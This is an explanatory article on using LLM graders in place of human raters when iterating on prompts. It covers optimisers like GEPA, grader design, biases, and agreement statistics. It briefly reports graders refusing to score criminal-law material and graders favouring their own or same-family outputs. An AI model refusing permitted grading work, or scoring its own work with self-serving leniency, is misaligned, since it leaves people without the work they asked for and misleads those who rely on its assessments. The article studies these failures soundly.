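# Using automated LLM graders in place of human judgment when improving prompts

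## How prompts are improved with an automated grader

A prompt is the text that gives a large language model (LLM) its instructions, such as which documents to rely on, how long to write and when to decline. A phrasing that works on one model can fail on another, or on the same model after an update, and it is hard to tell how well a prompt will work by reading it. People who build products on these models therefore change the prompt, run both versions on the same inputs, score the outputs and keep the version that did better. Repeating this process is called *prompt iteration*.

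Scoring outputs is the expensive part of improving a prompt. For some tasks, a few lines of code can score an output by comparing a number in it with the correct one. Most writing can't be checked this way, and the usual alternative to paying people to read all the outputs is to have a second language model read them. That model, together with its instructions, is called a *grader* (researchers also write "LLM judge" or "autograder"). The written criteria in its instructions are its *rubric*, which a human rater can also use.

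### One round of the loop

Suppose a team is improving the prompt of an assistant that answers questions about statutes. It could use material like that in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which collected 876 questions about fire-safety law from a South Korean government petition portal, each with the National Fire Agency's official answer. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area when officials decide if a storey is "windowless", a classification that can make sprinklers mandatory. The decree that defines windowless floors doesn't settle this but refers to a building decree, which measures floor area from the centrelines of the walls. An assistant that has found only the first decree can write a fluent, confident answer that is wrong, and the grader has to catch the error.

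In an invented example, a team tests every version of a prompt on the same 200 questions. The current prompt reads "Answer the question using the documents provided." The assistant answers all 200, and the grader marks each answer 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. 116 answers pass, an average of 0.58. A team member reads the failures, sees that many stop at the first decree, and adds the sentence "If a document refers to another provision for a definition, apply that provision." The assistant answers the questions again, and this time 124 pass, an average of 0.62. The team keeps the new sentence and tries another change. If the average had fallen, the team would have removed the sentence before trying something else.

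In symbols, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the fixed inputs, $y_i(p)$ the output that prompt $p$ produces on input $x_i$, and $g(x, y)$ the grader's score. The prompt's score is the average

$$S_g(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i, y_i(p)\big),$$

and the rule is to replace $p$ with the changed prompt $p'$ if $S_g(p') > S_g(p)$. Now let $h(x, y)$ be the score that a careful human rater would have given. What the team wants to know is whether $S_h(p') > S_h(p)$. The loop checks the first inequality, and the team then acts as if it had checked the second.

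Measuring $h$ directly would take a lot of expert time. Suppose a lawyer needs three minutes to read a question, the official answer and the assistant's answer, and to give a mark. (The three minutes are also invented, and probably too low.) Rating one version of the prompt then takes ten hours, and rating fifteen versions, a modest number for a week's work, takes 150. Earlier ratings are little help, because a changed prompt produces changed answers. Yang, Zheng and Lin (2025), in *PLHF*, identify this as the bottleneck, because the experts have to judge every sample again after any change to the prompt. They instead collect one round of human ratings, tune a grader until it reproduces them, and use the grader for all scoring after that.

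### Forms of grading

In the round above the grader saw one answer at a time and gave it a mark. This is single-output grading, and the mark can take several shapes. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists pass or fail, a rating on a scale such as 1 to 10, and a count, for instance of the mistakes in a response. The pass/fail grader of Chae and colleagues has a very short rubric. It must return a single character, 1 if the answer is "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" and 0 otherwise, with no explanation. (The gold answer is the official one.)

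In pairwise grading, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of both pairwise grading and grading one answer at a time. Grading answers one at a time may miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would catch, and the scores are likely to drift if the model behind the grader changes. Pairwise grading requires many more comparisons as the number of prompt versions grows, since ten versions make 45 pairs. This is less of a problem when improving a prompt than when ranking chatbots, because the team only needs to compare each new version with the current one. But those comparisons don't give the team a common scale for comparing version 12 with version 3.

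Either form can work with or without a reference answer. The statute team has official answers to give the grader. A team whose assistant writes condolence letters has none, so its grader must judge on the rubric alone. A reference answer can make a large difference when answers are either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the researchers first had it solve each problem separately and then included that solution in the grader's instructions, it did so in only 3. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers it was shown had misled it.

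The choice of form can decide what a team believes about a change. Chae and colleagues graded the same answers in two ways, both times with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One measure was the pass/fail mark. The other was the share of cases in which the grader preferred the model's answer to the official one. The results for Exaone 3.5, a Korean model with 7.8 billion parameters, were these:

| What the model received | Marked correct | Preferred to the official answer |
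|---|---|---|
| The question only | 14.0% | 15.1% |
| The question and five retrieved documents | 32.9% | 14.1% |
| The question and the right documents | 47.3% | 13.5% |

Giving the model the right documents more than tripled its score on the pass/fail mark. Its score on the preference measure fell by a point and a half, which could easily be chance on at most 876 questions. Part of the explanation must be that the preference measure compares every answer with the agency's own, which is hard to beat, and never compares the answers with and without the documents to each other. Still, a team that had chosen the preference measure would have rejected a change that produced a very large improvement on the pass/fail mark.

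### Iteration by hand and by optimiser

An *optimiser* is a program that takes over from the person who reads the failures and thinks of changes. It proposes new versions of the prompt, has them scored and selects among them. One in current use is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of language models, includes it. According to Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts* (updated in September 2026), the optimisation command in Google's kit for building AI agents runs the same algorithm.

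GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a set of example inputs and a metric, meaning anything that turns an output into a number. It sets part of the examples aside as a validation set. Then it repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

1. It picks an existing version of the prompt and runs it on a handful of the remaining examples.
2. The metric scores the outputs and, where possible, adds a comment on what went wrong.
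3. A second language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and the comments, and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same handful. If the average has risen, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation set. It picks each version to revise from those that hold the best score on at least one validation example, rather than always taking the current leader, so later versions can build on a prompt that is mediocre overall but handles one awkward case well. Step 1 uses three examples by default, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. A revision therefore enters the pool on the basis of three scored outputs, and the validation set is the main test of which revisions are better.

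DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* gives a small demonstration that starts from a one-sentence prompt for "a classical haiku". GEPA turned the prompt into a long list of requirements covering syllable counts, tense, the number of adjectives and the handling of place names. A small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, passing the 82.4% that a much larger model had reached without optimisation. The metric was ordinary code that counted features such as lines and syllables, so a higher score meant that the haiku did better on exactly what the code counts. Where code can't do the counting, as with the statute answers, a grader replaces the code, and its comments go straight to the model that writes the next prompt. The guide's remark that "the optimizer selects for what the metric rewards" is meant as a recommendation.

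An optimiser also needs too many ratings for a person to supply, at least for the inner loop. According to DSPy's figures, GEPA's lightest setting makes about 1,330 metric calls on a task with 100 examples and two prompts to tune, and the heaviest makes about 2,045. At a hypothetical three minutes each, a person would need 66 hours for the light run and 102 for the heavy one (somewhat less in practice, since some calls score the same output twice), and the optimiser would have to wait for each rating. Other tools use smaller budgets that are still too large for a human rater. For example, Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* recommends 50 to 100 sample inputs and allows 10 to 20 rounds of rewriting.

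A prompt chosen from many candidates can end up fitting the particular examples it was tuned on. The standard precaution is to check the result on a *held-out set* of inputs that played no part in the iteration. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual arrangement. Its optimiser used 100, 200 or 300 examples, split equally into a training half, whose failures guided the rewriting, and a validation half, whose scores determined the winning prompt. A separate test set was used once, at the end. DSPy's GEPA optimiser does not require this split, and validates on the training examples if the user supplies no validation set. A held-out set shows whether the gain carries over to new inputs, but if the same grader scores those too, it doesn't show whether the grader was right.

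### Where the practice came from

The habit of trusting a language model to grade answers goes back largely to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Users clearly preferred some new chatbots to others, but the tests of the day, mostly questions with short checkable answers, barely distinguished between them. The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to coding, and had six models answer them. Fifty-eight human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs as well.

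On the first question of each conversation, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Chance agreement would have been 50%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for chance. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which led researchers to accept the method. They still use this comparison to judge graders. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which is about a quite different subject, cites the 2023 study for the "standard practice" of calling a grader reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

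The result is now dated. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 version that the paper names for its case studies on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Today's graders are far stronger models and will probably do better, but the study did not test them. The study also compared different chatbots. GPT-4 and the raters agreed almost always when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. Two successive versions of a prompt that differ by a sentence will usually be close too.

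### Three questions about a grader

The grader may disagree with people about answers like these, so the statute team needs to check this before relying on it. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave a joke 7 out of 10 and an arithmetic practice problem 9 out of 10, while the intended users gave each a 5. The users found the joke not very funny and the problem far too easy. These are two picked examples, and a proper check needs many ratings and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

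Even if somebody else has already checked a grader against human experts, the agreement they found may not carry over to this task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of graders in medicine, found rates of agreement with experts from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. Since agreement varies that much within one field, a good figure from chatbot conversations is weak evidence of how well a grader will do on fire-safety law. UK AISI therefore wants researchers to test a grader on the specific task before they trust it.

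An automated grader may agree less with human judgment once prompts are selected for its scores. In the 2023 study, nobody had picked the chatbots' answers for their GPT-4 scores. When prompts are improved over fifteen rounds by hand, or a thousand calls by an optimiser, the final version is the one the grader scored highest, and some of its lead may come from the grader's mistakes. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, a guide to a tool that the company now lists under its legacy interfaces, warned that the results depend on the quality of the graders and told users to review every optimised prompt by hand before using it.

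## What determines the score a grader gives

The fire-safety grader of Chae and colleagues had a one-sentence rubric and returned a single character. Even a grader that small has several parts, and changing any of them can change the score it gives the same answer. Whoever builds a grader has to pick the model, write the rubric, and decide whether to include a reference answer or examples of rated outputs. They also have to decide whether the model reasons before it scores, how many times it scores each output, and how a program turns its text into a number.

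### The parts of a grader

The choice of model matters most when an answer can be wrong in a way that is hard to spot. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 models the same grading instructions. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness, the weakest model agreed with the label 64.5% of the time and the strongest 96.4%. On the MT-Bench comparisons from 2023, where the labels record what people preferred, agreement ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%. Grading an assistant that answers legal questions is closer to the JudgeBench task. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, compared three models with human experts on at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law, and used the model whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores as its grader.

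Most graders write some reasoning as well as a score. A language model produces its text in order, so the reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first. One grader prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) has the model solve the problem itself, write out its reasoning, and then give a score from 1 to 5.

A program then has to find the score in the grader's reply. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, take the last whole number and ask again if the reply doesn't end in a number from 1 to 10. Their prompt forbids any text after the rating, which matters because this rule would record a reply ending in "6/10" as a 10.

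Graders sometimes fail to return a usable score. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave usable verdicts on only 1,831 of 2,400 pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), some graders refused to score material that touched on criminal law, which would be a problem when grading a legal assistant. If the program silently drops such cases, the averages for two versions of a prompt may be based on different questions.

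### Five ways to build a grader

More elaborate instructions do not necessarily make a better grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- *Single rubric.* The grader gets the experts' own rubric, the scale, the question and the response, and gives a score in one call.
- *Metaprompting.* Another model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, explicit decision rules and worked examples.
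- *List of items.* The grader checks one required element at a time and marks it 0 or 1, and a program adds up the marks.
- *Criteria decomposition.* A model breaks the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program fits a weight to each.
- *DSPy optimisation.* The library described above rewrites the grader's prompt and adds example ratings, so as to bring down the grader's error.

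The researchers tried these on four benchmarks that experts had already scored. PERSUADE has school essays marked from 1 to 6 (they used 235), and HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, marked from 0 to 3 for how far the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers about laboratory biology, each with its own list of required elements. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence, marked from 0 to 6. The five grader models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of them well behind today's best. The error is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. These are the figures for GPT-4.1, with a weaker model in the last column:

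| Benchmark | Single rubric | Items or criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy | Weaker model, single rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4 | 13.6 (criteria) | 13.1 | 20.2 | 28.6 (Prometheus 2) |
| HarmBench | 9.8 | 23.5 (criteria) | 43.6 | 46.9 | 34.6 (Prometheus 1) |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 14.4 (items) | 12.9 | 12.2 | none |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 8.6 (items) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 12.9 (GPT-4.1 nano) |

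The study's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This cut is relative to the last column, where a weaker model used the same rubric, so it measures the benefit of using a better model. The 9 points are the gap to GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA logs. The larger figures, from 21 to 25 points depending on the model, are the gap on HarmBench to Prometheus, an open model that its developers had trained specially for grading. Dev and colleagues attribute the lead over Prometheus mainly to Prometheus's older and weaker base model.

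The evidence for a simple rubric comes from comparing the methods within each model. Across five models and four benchmarks, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of 20 comparisons and tied for the lowest in one more. Some of the margins are tiny, and on the essays metaprompting did about as well for most models. Checking item by item helped the smaller models on the biology answers, where it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. Smaller models may lose track of twenty requirements in one prompt that larger models can handle together.

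Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts did worse because they fitted synthetic examples and then failed on real ones. DSPy needs rated examples to optimise against, and the researchers made synthetic ones to avoid using up their expert ratings. GPT-4.1 wrote a response meant to deserve a certain score, another model scored it, and the researchers kept the response only if the two scores matched. Their criteria trees, whose weights came from the same kind of data, also did worse on real essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the error was about 9% on synthetic essays and 14% on real ones. The fitted weights gave 49% of the essay mark to structure and coherence and only 15% to the use of evidence, a balance that isn't in the experts' rubric.

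The optimised essay prompt that the study prints also uses the wrong scale. It asks for a score from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), although the experts marked from 1 to 6. One of its example essays, a letter that opens "Dear, Principle", has a score of 4, which is the top mark on the new scale but means "adequate mastery" on the experts' scale. Unless somebody converted the scores afterwards, no essay could get a 5 or 6, even if the experts had given it one. Something similar may have happened on the DNA logs, where four of the five models had exactly the same error with DSPy, 18.8%. Those four models probably all gave the same scores, perhaps a single score for every log.

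I would not conclude from this that optimising a grader is hopeless.

The optimiser here had only synthetic ratings, whereas the PLHF method of Yang and colleagues tunes its grader on real ones. The RAND results show that a tuned grader needs to be checked against real ratings before anyone uses it.

The study also compared the simple grader with non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, which took about five hours and cost $300 per person. GPT-4.1 with the single rubric came 3 points closer to the experts' scores than they did, and marked 47 essays in ten seconds for 19 cents. On the biology answers, its lead over three research assistants was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

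### Criteria, example ratings and repeated scoring

Lail and Markham tested smaller additions to a grader on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of which is known to be the best. The grader scores each answer separately from 1 to 10 and succeeds on a question only if the best answer gets the highest score, with no tie. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which asks about general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the questions.

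Adding one sentence about what matters for the type of question raised this by 3.0 points, at almost no cost. For maths, the sentence listed valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer as the criteria. The largest improvement was in maths, where GPT-5.4 went from 61.2% to 73.2%. But the same sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's maths result from 75.3% to 68.1%, and from 89.0% to 75.3% when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer. A criterion that helps one model can hurt another, so a team that changes the model behind its grader should test the rubric again.

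Averaging eight scores per answer, without the extra sentence, raised GPT-5.4's result by 9.8 points, to 81.5%. Making both changes raised it to 83.6%. The best result in the study was 85.8%, from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with both changes. About 70% of the gain from averaging came from the first three scores.

Much of that gain comes from breaking ties. With a single whole-number score per answer, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. Breaking the ties at random would have lifted the single-score result to about 82%, as high as averaging did, if every tie had been between the best answer and one rival. That assumption is generous, but the estimate suggests that the 9.8-point gain overstates how much averaging improved the grader's judgment. A team that compares two prompts by their average score over 200 questions has less to gain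 from averaging repeated scores, because a tie on one question does no harm.

Example ratings helped less. Lail and Markham put one answer with its score into the prompt. This added 1 to 2 points when the grader scored once and nothing when it scored eight times. An example from a different type of question worked about as well as one from the same type, so the example seems to have made the grader use the scale more consistently without giving it information about the task.

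### Information that the assistant lacks

A grader can also have facts that the assistant did not. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls this *privileged information*, meaning anything that makes grading easier and that the graded model does not see. It can be a worked solution, guidelines for a particular question, human ratings of earlier answers, or the government's official answers in the fire-safety example. A grader that has the solution only needs to compare the answer with it, which is easier than solving the problem, so a weaker model can grade a stronger one.

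Giving graders a reference solution had a large effect on Olympiad maths. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and five models graded the same pairs with and without the reference solution. The reference solution raised every model's correlation with the experts, by 0.18 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, going from 0.34 to 0.71. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, which was better than Sonnet without the reference solution but somewhat worse than Sonnet with it.

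On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, privileged information more than doubled the graders' correlation with the average of five human raters and raised two Gemini 1.5 models above the level of a single rater. The reference answers helped most. The graders also had guidelines that a model had distilled from human ratings on the same questions, which may have given them some of the raters' opinions. On the first version of RewardBench, guidelines alone raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%.

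All these models date from 2024, and a reference solution would be less useful to a current model that can solve the maths problems unaided. A reference may still supply information the model lacks, such as how a particular ministry interprets a decree. The benefit also depends on the reference being correct and complete, since a grader that relies on a flawed reference may mark down a correct answer for differing from it.

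### Random and consistent error

The same grader can give the same answer a 7 on one attempt and an 8 on the next. Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to 0 should remove the randomness, but some remains with models that run on a provider's servers. Lail and Markham gained 4.6 points by averaging eight scores at temperature 0, which would have made no difference if the eight scores had been identical.

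Averaging works against this kind of error only. In the notation used earlier, let $h(x, y)$ be the score that a careful human would give, and $g_j(x, y)$ the grader's score on attempt $j$. Then

$$g_j(x, y) = h(x, y) + b(x, y) + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a random error that differs between attempts and averages out to zero, and $b(x, y)$ is a consistent error that is the same every time. If $\varepsilon_j$ has a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, the average of $k$ independent attempts has a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The consistent error stays at $b(x, y)$ however large $k$ is.

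In the experiments on RewardBench 2, $\sigma$ was about 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Averaging eight attempts at grading the same answer reduces the random error to 0.11. Scoring 200 different answers once each reduces the random error of their average to about 0.02, so a team that averages over its whole test set has already removed most of this error. But if the grader gave long answers 0.3 points too many on every attempt and every question, for example, the average of 200 long answers would still be 0.3 points too high.

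When a team compares two prompts, a grader's consistent error cancels out if it affects both scores equally, but not if the new prompt changes something the grader overrates. The sentence that told the statute assistant to follow references to other provisions probably makes its answers longer, so a grader that overrates length would favour the new prompt even if the answers had not improved.

Shaik and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in a small experiment. They used four small open models to compare 100 pairs of answers, with each model always picking the most probable next word to avoid deliberate randomness. Repeating each comparison unchanged never changed a verdict, but swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this effect.

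### Testing for known biases

A bias is a consistent error that researchers can trace to a feature that shouldn't affect the score. They usually test for one by changing only that feature and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send the original prompt twice and subtract the changes that repetition alone produces. If swapping two answers changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 9, they count an excess of 6.

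*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. In tests, the excess preference for one position was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, the two older graders, and at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026. Reasoning probably reduces the bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models in general, found that the bias was worst in small models and nearly vanished when models reasoned at length before answering.

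Other recent measurements are much less reassuring. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required the grader to name a winner and found that swapping two summaries reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, both open models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one set of long texts. These figures include random changes, but a likelier reason the measurements differ is that some pairs are much closer in quality than others.

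Lukassen and colleagues found evidence for this in typed decision models, a new type of grader that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In most of their tests, a misleading cue reversed 30% of the verdicts to which the model had given a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. Verdicts on answers from successive versions of a prompt tend to be in the low-probability group, so a team should expect more reversals than the best published figures suggest.

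The position that graders prefer also varies. The graders in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, on average favoured the first answer on every criterion. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and it chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 of them, and whichever came first for one. The standard remedy for either preference is to have the grader compare every pair in both orders, then average the results or count a contradiction as a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons.

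*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. One way to test for it is to pad an answer with words that add nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, but all five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested scored them lower, and often rejected a better answer because it was padded. Another test compares the grader with human raters, who have their own preferences about length. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human raters did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less than the raters did. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 graders. The old warning that graders favour long answers is therefore a poor guide to a current model, which may even err in the opposite direction.

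The 2026 models reacted to emotional tone and invented citations about as strongly as the older ones did. They tended to judge a better answer less favorably once it included a made-up source, which may be sound judgment, since some of the sources were implausible. A team whose new prompt asks for citations should run this test with real citations.

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of models from the same developer (its "family"), more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers for the good reason that they are better. Researchers have found several ways round this:

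- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the grader's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions that the grader itself got wrong, and asks whether it favours its own wrong answer more than an equally poor one from a comparable model.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, holds the answer fixed and compares the rank that its own model gives it with the rank that outside graders give it.

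In the medical study, every grader ranked its own answers higher than the outside graders did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the graders must mostly be responding to the text itself. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards models from their own families, after adjusting for each grader's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. Zhou and colleagues found that privileged information reduced errors linked to length and formatting but did not reduce self-preference.

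Self-preference is a serious problem for a team choosing between two assistants from different developers. It matters less for a team comparing two prompts on one assistant, because the same model writes both sets of answers and the grader's bias toward that model's style should raise both scores by a similar amount.

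## Checking a grader against human ratings

Swapping the order of two answers or padding one can show that a grader reacts to something irrelevant. To check whether its scores are right, a team needs people to rate the same outputs. These ratings are the *human reference*, and the check can't be more reliable than they are.

### The human reference

For the fire-safety questions, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers independently. Chae and colleagues argue that the raters needed no legal training because they had the official answer and the relevant provisions in front of them. Their argument is plausible when raters mark answers against a reference, but not when they have to work out the law themselves.

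For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three people score each of 1,994 answers to questions about documents, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparison with a reference answer. The raters were professionals in North America with degrees and relevant expertise. They studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot before continuing. Training like this makes raters more consistent, partly because it teaches them the study's own conventions, such as when an incomplete answer earns 0.5.

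Some checks use a single rater. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well language models set up statistical predictions, and one of the two researchers rated a sample of responses to check the grader. A check with one rater can't show how often a second person would have disagreed, and it counts the rater's mistakes as errors by the grader.

Raters should also work blind, without knowing which prompt produced an output or what score the grader gave it. Someone who has worked on a new prompt will tend to see its merits. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly blind evaluation of a chatbot for students who want to postpone an exam. Three people marked which of ten passages held the answer to each question, without seeing which ones the system had retrieved.

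When raters disagree, the team has to settle on one score or keep them all. Suppose three people give an answer 0, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 2. The median is 2, which hides the disagreement, and the average is 1.33, a score nobody gave. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the most confident rater decide. Storing every rating is safest, because the team can still compute a median or an average later but can't recover from a single score how much the raters disagreed.

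The rate at which human raters agree with each other is the natural benchmark for a grader. If two lawyers give the same mark to only 80% of the answers, it makes little sense to demand 95% agreement from a grader. But a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each rater gives the right pass/fail mark to 80% of the answers, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the answers, while a grader that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues.

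Agreement can also be high because the human raters and the grader make the same mistake. The two fire-safety raters and the grader all used the agency's official answers. If one of those answers had been out of date, all three could have given the same wrong mark.

### What each statistic misses

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, written $p_o$, the share of outputs that the grader and the human mark the same way. A poor grader can still score high on it. If the human passes 95% of the outputs, a grader that passes everything agrees with the human 95% of the time.

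*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let $p_g(c)$ and $p_h(c)$ be the shares of outputs that the grader and the human put in category $c$. If the two gave out their marks independently, they would agree on a share $p_e$ of the outputs, and kappa compares the actual agreement with that:

$$p_e = \sum_c p_g(c)\,p_h(c), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On a scale with more than two steps, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* counts the distance:

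$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}},$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that got $i$ from the grader and $j$ from the human, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, usually $|i-j|$ or its square.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is also one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it works for any number of raters, even when some of them skipped outputs. *Fleiss' kappa* also handles more than two raters, but it ignores the order of the scores, which can change the result a good deal. In Farinas and colleagues' study, the three raters' scores for the correctness of the exam chatbot's answers had an alpha of 0.69 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, because the raters often split between 1 and 2.

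For numerical scores, researchers also use the *correlation* between the grader's scores and the human ones, and the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between them. Every one of these measures can look good while the grader is making a particular kind of mistake:

| Statistic | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of outputs with the same mark | Agreement by luck; whether the grader is too strict or too lenient |
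| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance between two raters | Strict or lenient; the size of a disagreement |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with smaller penalties for near misses | Strict or lenient |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance in a whole group | Which rater is out of line |
| Correlation | Whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together | Constant strictness or leniency; a squeezed scale |
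| Mean absolute error | Average distance between the scores | Strict or lenient; whether the grader tells outputs apart at all |

A grader that scores every output one point below its human rating still has a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. Mean absolute error can be modest even if a grader gives every output the same middling score, as some of the optimised graders in the RAND study may have done.

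### The fire-safety grader

Chae and colleagues published the full comparison between their pass/fail grader and the human ratings, so it is possible to work everything out from four numbers:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The two agree on $61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3\%$ of the answers. Chance agreement is $0.621 \times 0.720 + 0.379 \times 0.280 = 0.553$, so

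$$\kappa = \frac{0.883 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} \approx 0.74.$$

The two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, which is above the range of 0.61 to 0.80 that counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale from 1977.

Almost all the grader's errors went the same way. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer the raters had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one they had rejected. It accepted 62.1% of the answers overall and the raters accepted 72.0%, so it understated the assistant's accuracy by about ten points. Agreement (88.3%) and kappa (0.74) don't depend on the direction of the errors. If the two error rates were swapped, both measures would be the same, but the grader would overstate accuracy by about ten points.

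If the human mark is taken as the truth, two other figures measure the grader's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here $61.2 / 72.0 = 85\%$. *Specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here $27.1 / 28.0 = 97\%$. A team can use both figures to correct the grader's average score.

The grader's strictness came largely from the reference answers. Some official answers were short, and the grader tended to fail answers that gave more detail. It also failed some answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. It was too lenient in the few cases where an answer was generic, for instance one that didn't name the Ministry of National Defense as the responsible body. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so any self-preference should have raised its marks, but the strictness outweighed it.

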